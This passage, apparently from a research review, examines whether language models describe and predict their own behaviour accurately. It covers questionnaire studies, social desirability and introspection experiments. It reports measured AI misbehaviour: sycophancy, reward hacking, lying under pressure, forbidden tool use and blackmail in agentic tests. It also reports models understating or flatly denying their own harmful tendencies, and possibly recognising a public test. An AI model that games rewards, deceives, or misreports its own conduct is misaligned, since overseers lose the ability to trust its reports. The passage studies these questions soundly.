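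Individual cases show that any suppression would have to be selective. Post-training lowered the distress score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from .47 to .08 and widened its gap from −.02 to +.37. In the similar Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the previous generation, it raised the score from .35 to .42 and narrowed the gap from +.17 to +.04. For the OLMo models, whose developer publishes intermediate stages, the large changes came when the models were trained to imitate example replies, before training on preferences and rewards.

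The researchers suggest that developers set stricter limits on self-description for their most capable models. They had not planned to test the effect of model size, and say the result needs confirmation on new models. Larger models may also simply be better at recognising that a statement about a pounding heart doesn't apply to them. Base models would not show this pattern if they don't treat the neutral prompt as a question about an AI. The word "suppress" implies that the model would otherwise make the claim, or that there is something to report, but someone who says "I don't have a headache, but people sometimes do" isn't suppressing anything.

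Plisiecki and colleagues also point to a strong negative correlation between the distress score and the self/human gap. In the 41 models it ranged from −.84 to −.94, depending on the version of the questionnaire. They acknowledge that this is partly mechanical, because the gap already contains the self score with a minus sign. A simple calculation shows how much of it could be. If the self scores and the human-simulation scores were completely unrelated, the correlation would be

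corr(gap, self) = −1 / √(1 + k²),

where k is the spread of the human-simulation scores divided by the spread of the self scores. The researchers report that the spread under human simulation was 40 per cent of the neutral spread. With k = .4, the formula gives −.93, so a correlation of the observed size needs no gate at all. (The calculation is approximate because the gap leaves out the reversed statements.)

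The correlation changes from −.45 in base models to −.86 in post-trained ones, which the team interprets as post-training turning a loose asymmetry into a policy. This interpretation has the same weakness, because the correlation would also strengthen if post-training made models agree more about typical people while they continued to differ about themselves. The levels in the table of quarters are better evidence, because they show directly that some models reject statements for themselves that they partly accept for people.

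### Socially desirable answers

People filling in questionnaires tend to choose answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. A model might do this too, more when it describes itself than when it describes an average person. The distress scale can't separate this from a reluctance to claim experiences, because most of its statements are both emotional and unflattering.

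In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that older models tended to give socially desirable answers. They gave the models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. With ten items instead of one, the shift was 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

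Salecha and colleagues suggest that the models inferred that someone was assessing their personality. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that they came from a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had roughly the same effect as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only one item. Answers might also shift because a model tries to be consistent with its earlier answers in the same prompt, but that can't explain the single-item result, where there were no earlier answers.

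A tendency to agree did not explain the whole shift either. When the researchers reversed all the items, so that agreeing indicated less of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell by about half, to .54 standard deviations. Plisiecki and colleagues presented every item separately, but their neutral prompt also told the model that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire, so these results still bear on the self/human contrast.

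Recent models still describe themselves favourably. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and that their answers were more concentrated. The models' scores overlapped most with people's on extraversion. The high scores may be accurate if the models really are more reliable and polite than the average person.

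Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to keep models from choosing answers that made them look good. They paired equally desirable statements about different traits, and the model had to choose which described it better. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was. In a separate check on 100 trait words, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings.

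Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then played 50 invented characters with known personality profiles. Each character answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers measured the effect of the instruction as

d = mean shift across characters / standard deviation of the shifts,

with positive values for shifts in the desirable direction. When the models rated statements one at a time, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly. With matched pairs, only 4 of 45 did.

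The matched pairs recovered the characters' true profiles less accurately, although most correlations with the targets stayed at .50 or above. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pairs, because the same 60 statements gave 60 ratings but only 30 paired choices. The d values are not comparable with the 1.20 standard deviations for GPT-4, because d divides the shift by how much shifts vary between characters. A modest shift that is nearly the same for every character therefore gives a large d.

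Okada and colleagues show that matched pairs make it hard for a model to improve a character's profile when instructed to. They don't show how much a model favors desirable answers about itself without that instruction, or that its answers to matched pairs are true. Matched pairs could still help researchers compare a model's answers about itself with its answers about people. Researchers could pair "My emotions often feel overwhelming" with an equally undesirable statement that doesn't involve feelings, and have the model choose once as itself and once as a typical person. If it chose the emotional statement much less often as itself, a bias toward desirable answers would be an unlikely explanation.

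### Checking both answers

Even matched pairs would not show whether the model describes itself or people accurately. Suppose a model predicts that in the Trust Game it would send its partner $8 of its $10 and that people would send $5. If it does send $8 and people send $5, it has correctly identified a difference. If both send $5, it has overestimated its own generosity. If both send $8, it has underestimated people's generosity. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so distinguishing the cases requires measuring what both the model and people send.

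A complete test would therefore collect a model's choices, people's choices and the model's predictions of both on identical items, then compare each prediction with the actual choices. A limited search found no such study, though one may exist. It did find two studies of economic games that examine models' choices, but neither uses models' predictions of their own choices and people's. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compares models' choices in trust games with those of human players. Without an assigned persona, none of the models behaved like a purely self-interested player. In the repeated game, only Claude initially trusted its partner as human players did, sending over 60 per cent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports four models' own decisions in games about sharing, cooperation and risk, with 100 valid responses per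 scenario.

The studies described earlier of how models predict people have other gaps. Mannekote and colleagues had no human players, and Liu, Geng and colleagues did not ask models to predict their own choices.

For some statements on the distress scale, researchers could check both the model's answer about itself and its answer about a typical person. They could give a model long tasks, measure whether it puts in "only as much effort as is strictly necessary", and compare the result with its self-description. They could then compare its answer for a typical person with human data. Human data could also be used to check the model's answer about a typical person for "My heart pounds or races", a statement that is literally false of any model. For "I am confused about how I feel", nobody has an agreed way to measure the right answer for a model, so researchers can't tell from a difference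 between the two framings whether the model is describing itself accurately.

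## Does a model predict itself better than it predicts AI assistants in general?

Researchers can test a model's predictions about itself by counting how often it gives in to a user or breaks a rule. In a September 2026 study, Blandfort and Pawar had models predict such rates for themselves and for capable AI agents in general. Across nine evaluations, the predictions about AI agents in general matched a model's own behaviour at least as well as its predictions about itself did. Other studies have found that models have a small advantage over outsiders in predicting their own behaviour, mostly on tasks that involve a single prompt the model has just read.

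### Predicting one rate in several ways

The study covers twelve model entries from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-nano. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, with reasoning off and with low-effort reasoning.

In the sycophancy test described earlier, each exam subject is one condition. Suppose Llama-3.3-70B answers 15 of the 20 questions in a subject correctly and abandons 6 of those answers when the user insists on another option. Its measured rate is then 40 per cent. There are several ways to predict that number:

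- **Direct self-report.** Llama reads a description of the situation and estimates in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. It answers 0.
- **Generic-agent question.** Llama estimates how often a capable AI assistant would change its answer. It answers 0 again.
- **Item-informed self-prediction.** Llama sees each of the 20 exchanges and predicts its own response to each one. The average is its prediction for the subject.
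- **Cross-model mean.** Nobody asks Llama anything. If the other models abandon 35 per cent of their correct answers in this subject on average, the forecast for Llama is 35 per cent.

Repeating this for every subject gives one correlation per method. For Llama, the correlation was .20 for the item-informed predictions and .37 for the cross-model mean. The direct self-report was 0 for every subject, so it counted as a correlation of zero.

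Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods. They chose the wording and settings on a development set, wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, and then scored the remaining test data once. The table shows the main correlations, averaged over all usable combinations of model and evaluation.

| Information available | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
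| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 (other models' self-predictions) |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | .19 | – | .28 (an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 | .35 (other models' self-predictions) |
| Other models' measured rates | – | – | .53 (the cross-model mean) |

More information improved models' predictions of themselves, but it also improved outsiders' predictions of them. Given a model's own record, the analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, beat the model by .10 (95 per cent interval .02 to .19). This might be because Claude Sonnet 4 is better at extrapolating from a list of numbers than many of the models it was compared with. To rule this out, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own records and each other's. The models predicted themselves and each other about equally well from these records, with correlations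 of .24 and .25 respectively.

The .35 for other models' self-predictions comes from an average over many models, which cancels out some of the random error in each one's predictions, so it doesn't mean that a single other model would predict the target better than the target predicts itself. The cross-model mean has a different advantage, because it uses measured behaviour that the models answering questions never saw. Blandfort and Pawar use this mean to find out how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model, not as a standard that self-predictions must meet.

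### How much is there to know about each model?

If all models behaved alike, a perfect self-prediction would look exactly like a perfect prediction about AI assistants. So for each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimate

self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing by c corrects for noise in the model's measured rates, and squaring turns the correlation into a share of the variation. With r_pool = .60 and c = .80, the other models account for 56 per cent of the real variation in this model's rates, and the remaining 44 per cent is specific to it.

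| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Self, exact questions | AI in general, exact questions | Cross-model mean | Self-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct answers in an exam subject | .43 | .40 | .83 | about .04 |
| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong option that earns more points | .29 | .38 | .89 | about .10 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | .37 | .43 | .67 | intermediate |
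| MASK | Lying under pressure | .20 | .37 | .73 | intermediate |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | .06 | .43 | .46 | .62 |
| τ² transfer | Handing an airline customer to a human | .22 | .02 | .38 | .69 |
| DiscrimEval | Effect of demographics on a decision | .26 | .26 | .31 | .76 |
| τ² policy | Breaking the airline's rules for a customer | .11 | −.09 | −.09 | about .97 |
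| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | .18 | .27 | .30 | not reported |

On capability, the models find the same subjects hard, so the near-tie between .43 and .40 means little. Even a model that knew all its peculiarities could hardly do better than one that knew how AI systems perform in general. A tie on DiscrimEval is more informative. About three quarters of the real variation there is specific to each model, and the model sees the complete test question. Yet it gained nothing from being asked about itself. (Only seven of the twelve entries had rates reliable enough to score.)

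Self-predictions beat the generic ones by .20 on both τ² evaluations, but the difference is probably noise. Each of those correlations rests on only seven conditions per model, and in the development data the generic-agent question did slightly better on both evaluations, at .06 against −.01 for policy and .25 against .22 for transfer.

The shares are rough because they depend on which models are in the pool, and because noise in the cross-model mean makes a model look more distinctive than it is. Blandfort and Pawar treat each share as an upper bound, since a model may be unable to report some of its stable quirks.

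These rates are hard to predict even from a model's behaviour in similar situations. In another of the fifteen methods, a separate model wrote new scenarios from the description of each condition, and the researchers ran the target model on them and counted its actions. The results correlated at only .14 with the rates on the real test questions, so a model could know its general tendencies quite well and still score badly. On agentic misalignment, however, the new scenarios reached .56 while the item-informed self-predictions reached .18, so the models' actions in that evaluation followed a pattern that their predictions missed.

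### Whose behaviour do the predictions fit?

A more direct test compares each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. If the predictions contain something specific to the model, they should fit its own behaviour best. The item-informed predictions correlated at .27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of .02. This comparison is between individual models, so averaging doesn't favour either side.

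The self-advantage on capability fell from .17 in the development data to .03 in the test data, and on PropensityBench it fell from .21 to −.11. With only the development data, the study might have reported self-knowledge on both.

Blandfort and Pawar also had six models make predictions about themselves and each other by name. Given only descriptions of the exam subjects, the models scored .16 when predicting themselves and .15 when predicting each other. Every other model predicted Llama-3.3-70B better than Llama predicted itself.

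When the models saw the exact exam questions, this changed to .41 for themselves and .21 for each other in the development data. The gap is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears, because a model's predictions about another named model fitted its own behaviour (.28) better than the named model's (.21). Apparently, a model that reads an exam question starts to work it out. How well this goes is information that an outsider lacks, and it seems to affect the model's predictions about anyone, including itself. People do something similar when they judge a crossword clue easy because they solved it.

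A self-prediction could still add something to what the other models' behaviour already reveals. Partial correlation measures this:

partial r = (r_sb − r_sm · r_mb) / √[(1 − r_sm²)(1 − r_mb²)],

where s stands for the self-predictions, b for the model's behaviour and m for the cross-model mean. Suppose self-predictions correlate at .40 with behaviour and at .50 with the cross-model mean, which itself correlates at .80 with behaviour. The numerator is .40 − .50 × .80 = 0, so the whole .40 could come from a pattern that all models share.

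The partial correlation averaged .04 (interval −.06 to .14) for direct self-reports. For item-informed self-predictions it averaged .12 (.05 to .20), mainly because of DiscrimEval and sycophancy. The second result is the study's best evidence that self-predictions contain something beyond the common pattern. It is still weak evidence of privileged access, because an outsider who read the test questions carefully might notice signals that the cross-model mean for this particular pool misses.

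A further check is evidence against privileged access. In the development data, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general correlated with the difference between the model's own rate and the cross-model mean. If asking about the model itself brought out self-knowledge, a model that placed itself above other agents should in fact have been above them. Across four versions of the questions, the correlations were between −.03 and .05, and every interval included zero.

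If the description before a question about AI agents in general addresses the model as "you", the model might simulate its own response and attribute it to those agents. But results still barely differed when the researchers rewrote the description without "you" and changed only whether the final question asked about the model or about AI agents in general. The difference was .01 with a description and −.01 with the exact questions.

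### The flattering shift

Asking about the model itself did change how high the predictions were. The table shows the signed bias (negative means understatement) when the models had only a description.

| Evaluation | About itself | About AI in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −.02 | +.31 | −.32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −.33 | −.17 | −.17 |
| MASK | −.34 | −.19 | −.14 |
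| Sycophancy | −.08 | +.05 | −.13 |
| PropensityBench | −.42 | −.35 | −.06 |
| τ² policy | −.12 | −.05 | −.06 |
| τ² transfer | −.38 | −.11 | −.27 |
| Capability | −.08 | −.15 | +.07 |

In the first six rows, where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions for themselves were .15 lower on average than their predictions for AI agents in general, with an interval of .11 to .19. The difference was .09 when the models saw the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the self-predictions were higher. A general habit of giving low numbers about oneself would have lowered the capability predictions too. (Some differences are off by .01 because of rounding.)

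This resembles what Epley and Dunning found in students, who overestimated their own generosity more than their peers'. The students also expected a crowd to make other people less helpful but not themselves. Similarly, on PropensityBench, the models gave a flat denial in every condition when asked directly about themselves, while their answers about AI agents in general varied and correlated at .26 with the models' own behaviour.

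A more flattering prediction is sometimes more accurate. On reward hacking, the models were nearly right about themselves on average and much too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself reduced the average understatement of the measured rates, with bias going from −.19 to −.07. It didn't bring the typical prediction closer to the measured rate, and the mean absolute error rose slightly, from .25 to .27. With the exact questions, the bias went from −.09 to −.02 and the error from .23 to .24.

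Flattery may not be the whole explanation either. The models estimated their own rate of handing a customer to a human at .27 below that of AI agents in general, although doing so is hardly misconduct. Blandfort and Pawar noticed that "would you" tends to elicit a policy, such as "I would not", whereas a question about AI agents elicits an estimate of frequency. A policy of never doing something becomes a prediction of 0 per cent, however often the model does it. In the development data, 72 per cent of the individual direct self-reports were exactly 0, compared with 49 per cent of the answers when only the subject of the question changed.

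The wording of the question also affects the predictions. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75 per cent to 0, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44 to 8 per cent. The predictions also became less correlated with behaviour, although the explanation should have made them more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully determine whether the models don't know their own rates or deliberately understate them, although the denials persisted when the questions let a model answer anonymously. They added the comparison of levels after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but they had correctly predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the rates.

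### Larger models

Self-knowledge might appear only in the most capable models. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar compared the frontier entries with the smaller ones on the four evaluations where both had enough variation to score. The frontier models' direct self-reports were better by .02 (interval −.12 to .17). They had aimed to show that any improvement was smaller than .05, but with so few models they couldn't rule out an improvement of .15. Across all twelve entries, self-reports were somewhat more accurate for models with higher exam scores (r = .48), but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample.

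Where frontier models got better at predicting themselves, they also got better at predicting AI assistants in general. Switching on reasoning improved GPT-5.5's item-informed self-predictions by .06 and its answers to the generic-agent question by .26. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were .19 and .28. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on both. Frontier models' predictions also fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own behaviour. These models seem to have better general information about how AI assistants respond, which they use to predict themselves as well as other assistants.

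In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model did not show the behaviour in any test condition, so there was no ranking to predict. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never took the harmful action in the agentic misalignment scenarios. They may be well behaved, or they may have recognised a well-known public test; the results don't show which. Two other acknowledged limitations are that the study used only low-effort reasoning and that a single percentage may lose information a model has. Of the study's thirteen advance predictions, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

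### Tests on single answers

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) used a similar control in the sampling-temperature experiment described earlier. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences no more accurately than the temperature used for each other's, and no more accurately than chance.

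Temperature is an unusual target because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so the model can infer it only from the tokens that come out. The model does have one possible advantage over outsiders, since it could notice that it had considered a word in its own sentence very unlikely. These four models evidently didn't use that information, but their failure is weak evidence about how well models know their own tendencies. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier paper by three of them, *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language* (2025), which reports a negative result in another area.

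A model can produce a plausible verbal report about itself from its training text, so asking for one may be the wrong approach. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a method from animal research, inferring self-knowledge from the models' choices in two games. He tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model answers hard questions as part of a team. It first sees how well its teammate did on 50 questions. It can then answer each new question or leave it to the teammate, and it should leave the ones it would get wrong. Ackerman knew from an earlier test which ones those were. He also controlled for signs of difficulty such as topic, question length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

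Many models tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong never exceeded .3. For the best model, the correlation reached almost .5 when Ackerman replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the model's earlier token probabilities. The models also followed misleading cues. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on these. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, achieved a team score higher than either player could have managed alone.

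Ackerman's controls account for how hard questions are for people, but not for how hard they are for AI systems. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models agreed almost completely on which exam subjects were difficult. A model could therefore delegate sensibly based on which questions language models in general get wrong. To rule this out, a researcher could test whether a model's delegation tracks its own errors more closely than other models' errors.

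In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, with its answer hidden, and a message that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game and in a neutral version, with a message that the response had been lost. On two sets of questions, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often when told they were wrong. Random choice, a preference for implausible options and added noise could not explain their results. When they switched, they favoured the option with the second-highest original token probability. The best models achieved only about half the change that perfect self-modelling would produce.

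Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did compare models with outsiders. They used four tasks and did not let the models reason in writing before they predicted:

- predict a particular word of the reply, such as the third;
- predict the probabilities it will state for two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
- identify which of several similar prompts produced a text it wrote;
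- write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word.

On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = .021). Scores on recognising the prompt ranged from 36 to 61 per cent, where guessing among the three options in the published prompt would give 33. Almost every model scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, but success there doesn't require self-knowledge, because two copies of a model make the same associations.

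The dilemma task comes closest to predicting a distribution. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's prediction of its answer after reasoning was much closer to that answer than its immediate answer was. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which severely penalises confident errors. If the reasoned answer is 50/50, an immediate answer of 95/5 has a divergence of .83, while a cautious prediction of 70/30 has one of .09. A model could therefore improve its score merely by becoming more cautious when asked about its future reasoning. The comparison also has no outside predictor, so it can't show that the model had information specific to itself.

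### When the model explains its answer

A model's explanation of an answer can also help predict how it will behave next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, one model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

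The researchers measured how much the explanation helped as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent is a gain of 33 per cent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the models.

Any sensible explanation might help, regardless of which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

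| Model family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The figures are averages over the top three models in each family, and rounding accounts for differences of 0.1. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, and the intervals all exclude zero. Part of the advantage could come from a hidden reasoning trace that the outsider didn't see, but the Gemma models don't produce such traces and they had an advantage too. This is the most convincing evidence of privileged access in models not trained for the task.

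The advantage is small, however. An outsider's explanation gave 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. If baseline accuracy is about 70 per cent, roughly what the reported gains imply, a three-point gain means about one more correct prediction in a hundred. The explanations could also mislead. For 5 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, all five predictor models made the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

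### Do the results conflict?

The studies that found a self-prediction advantage mostly concern one response, or responses to very similar prompts. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a single response may be easier to predict than a rate because the computation that will determine the response is already under way when the model reads the prompt, and a prediction can draw on it. A rate, such as the share of correct biology answers that the model abandons under pressure, comes from running the model on many prompts, so no single computation contains it. They base this hypothesis partly on a fine-tuning experiment in which models learned to predict single responses without getting better at predicting rates.

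The distinction doesn't fully settle the question, because the researchers' item-informed predictions also concern one prompt at a time. But the researchers averaged those predictions over up to 20 questions before scoring them, which may have hidden some self-knowledge. Suppose one model fails questions 3 and 11 out of 20 in a subject and another fails questions 5 and 14, so both have an error rate of 10 per cent. A model that could predict exactly which two questions it would fail would have a clear advantage when scored on individual questions, but none when scored on the error rate. Scoring the existing predictions question by question, against the model's own answers and those of other models, would show whether averaging hid any self-knowledge.

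Naphade and colleagues' result may also arise simply because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. When a model predicts another model's third word, it has little information except the word it would write itself, and that word will match its own answer more often than another model's. Under this report's definition, this can still count as privileged access, since outsiders can't use the same computation, but it doesn't require the model to hold any description of itself.

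Under Song and colleagues' stricter standard, a model introspects only if its way of learning about itself is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text to someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer. The third party may also query the model. At a temperature of zero, anyone can learn the first word of a reply by asking the question and reading one word, so predicting that word would not count as introspection. Predicting the outcome of a long line of reasoning without carrying it out could count, because a third party would have to run the model through the reasoning to learn the outcome. Whether a study has found introspection therefore depends partly on the definition, even when nobody disputes its data.

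Naphade and colleagues distinguish a model's predictions of its behaviour from its reports about its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They tested only the predictions. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (Anthropic, 2025) studies reports about activations. Blandfort and Pawar note that it reports an ability that grows with a model's capability, whereas they found no such trend for predictions of behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model might detect what it is currently representing without having any record of how often it gives in to users. It might also predict that rate well from general knowledge of AI assistants, without detecting anything inside itself.

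## Can a model be trained to predict itself?

Most of the models discussed so far had no special training in self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar point out that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so the models may have predicted themselves poorly only because nobody had taught them how. Since 2024, several groups have tried to teach models to do this, and the trained models answer questions about themselves more accurately. It is less clear whether they use information an outsider lacks. The training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict.

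### Two models learn about one

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that later work builds on or criticises. The researchers gave a model a short prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and recorded its answer at a temperature of zero. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on specialised examples) to answer a question about its own answer, such as what the second character would be. If the model had answered "Togo", the correct reply was "o". Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked" in the question. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

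M1 is the model that learns about itself. The researchers also trained a second model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour, then tested both on datasets that neither had seen in this training. If M1 relied only on patterns in the examples, M2 should have predicted M1's behaviour as well as M1 did. The table shows accuracies from the version Binder and colleagues published in 2025.

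| Model being predicted | By itself, before training | By itself, after training | By the other model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. After training, Llama predicted itself much better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage of self-prediction. More data didn't help GPT-4o predict Llama much better either, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

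Training a model on its own answers can also improve its predictions of how those answers are distributed. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should then predict that the second character will be "a" 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent. Binder and colleagues sampled answers and predictions 20 times per prompt at a temperature of 1. On a task with animal names, training Llama on its own answers reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while a different model trained on the same answers had a gap of 21.3. The training examples contained only Llama's answers at a temperature of zero, so they didn't show how often it would give other answers. Llama improved less on other properties.

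However, the model never wrote down a percentage, so this doesn't show that it could state its distribution. If it internally picks an animal and then reads off the second letter, its predictions will vary in the same way as its answers, even if it doesn't represent any probabilities. Binder and colleagues suggest this kind of mechanism, which they call self-simulation. In their example, the model reads "Near the summits of Mount", internally arrives at "Fuji", and then extracts the "u".

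They also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would follow. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour in 35.4 per cent of cases, its old behaviour in 21.7 per cent, and neither in the rest. If the model had relied on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched that behaviour more often than the new one. Self-simulation easily explains the result, because a model that predicts by computing its answer afresh will predict the answer it now gives.

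It would also explain where the method failed. Trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. A model can't work out a whole story internally before it writes the first word of its prediction. GPT-4o also failed to predict the third word of its output.

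Another failure involved a behaviour that evaluators care about more: whether a model changes its answer under influences such as the question "Are you sure?" The researchers trained models to predict these changes. Llama predicted its own with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. The training also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge, such as the ability to coordinate with copies of the same model.

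### Similarity and simulation

M1's advantage over M2 may require no self-knowledge, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Naphade's tests had the same problem. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this objection for models that differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. Training in both directions doesn't remove the problem, since each model still resembles itself more than it resembles the other. The changed-behaviour test doesn't remove it either, because the altered GPT-4o resembles itself more than it resembles its earlier version.

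A better test would include predictors that resemble M1 to different degrees. If a model very similar to Llama, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior almost as well as Llama did, similarity would explain most of the advantage. If it did much worse, the case for information specific to Llama would be stronger.

M2 may also be too weak a comparison. Binder and colleagues define introspection as reporting a fact that a stronger model could not report even if it had M1's training data. They gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour instead, which they assume are roughly as good. They acknowledge that a particular M2's failure doesn't prove the fact can't be derived from the data. Blandfort and Pawar consider the cross-model mean a stronger control than an imitator trained on a limited set of examples. For predicting the second letter of an animal's name, the equivalent control would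 be a vote among many models' actual answers, which Binder's test didn't include.

Even if M1's advantage is real, there is disagreement about what it shows. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

- **Privileged access.** The report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
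- **Second-order computation.** The model must produce the report from a representation of one of its own representations, such as "I arrived at this answer by guessing".

An experiment from their paper shows why the first condition is hard to meet. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's activations and shown that the model could learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input's word representations predicted the labels as well as the model did. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

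Singh and colleagues argue that Binder's result satisfies the first condition but not the second. A model that arrives at "Fuji" and then extracts the "u" treats "Fuji" as it would a word in the prompt, without needing to represent it as its own answer. They compare this to sentiment analysis, in which a model also reads off a property of its internal states, though nobody calls that introspection. They add that accuracy alone can't establish second-order computation, since a simple rule triggered by an internal state could produce the same correct reports. Their objection doesn't change how accurate the predictions are or how specific they are to the model.

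### Asking for weights that researchers put there

Predicting an answer is different from explaining what led to it. To test an explanation, researchers need to know the correct one, which they can arrange by training the cause into the model. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tell me about yourself*. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then report the new tendency, although the training examples never described it in words and the prompt gave no hint of it. The team also trained models to write insecure code, and these models could produce descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure".

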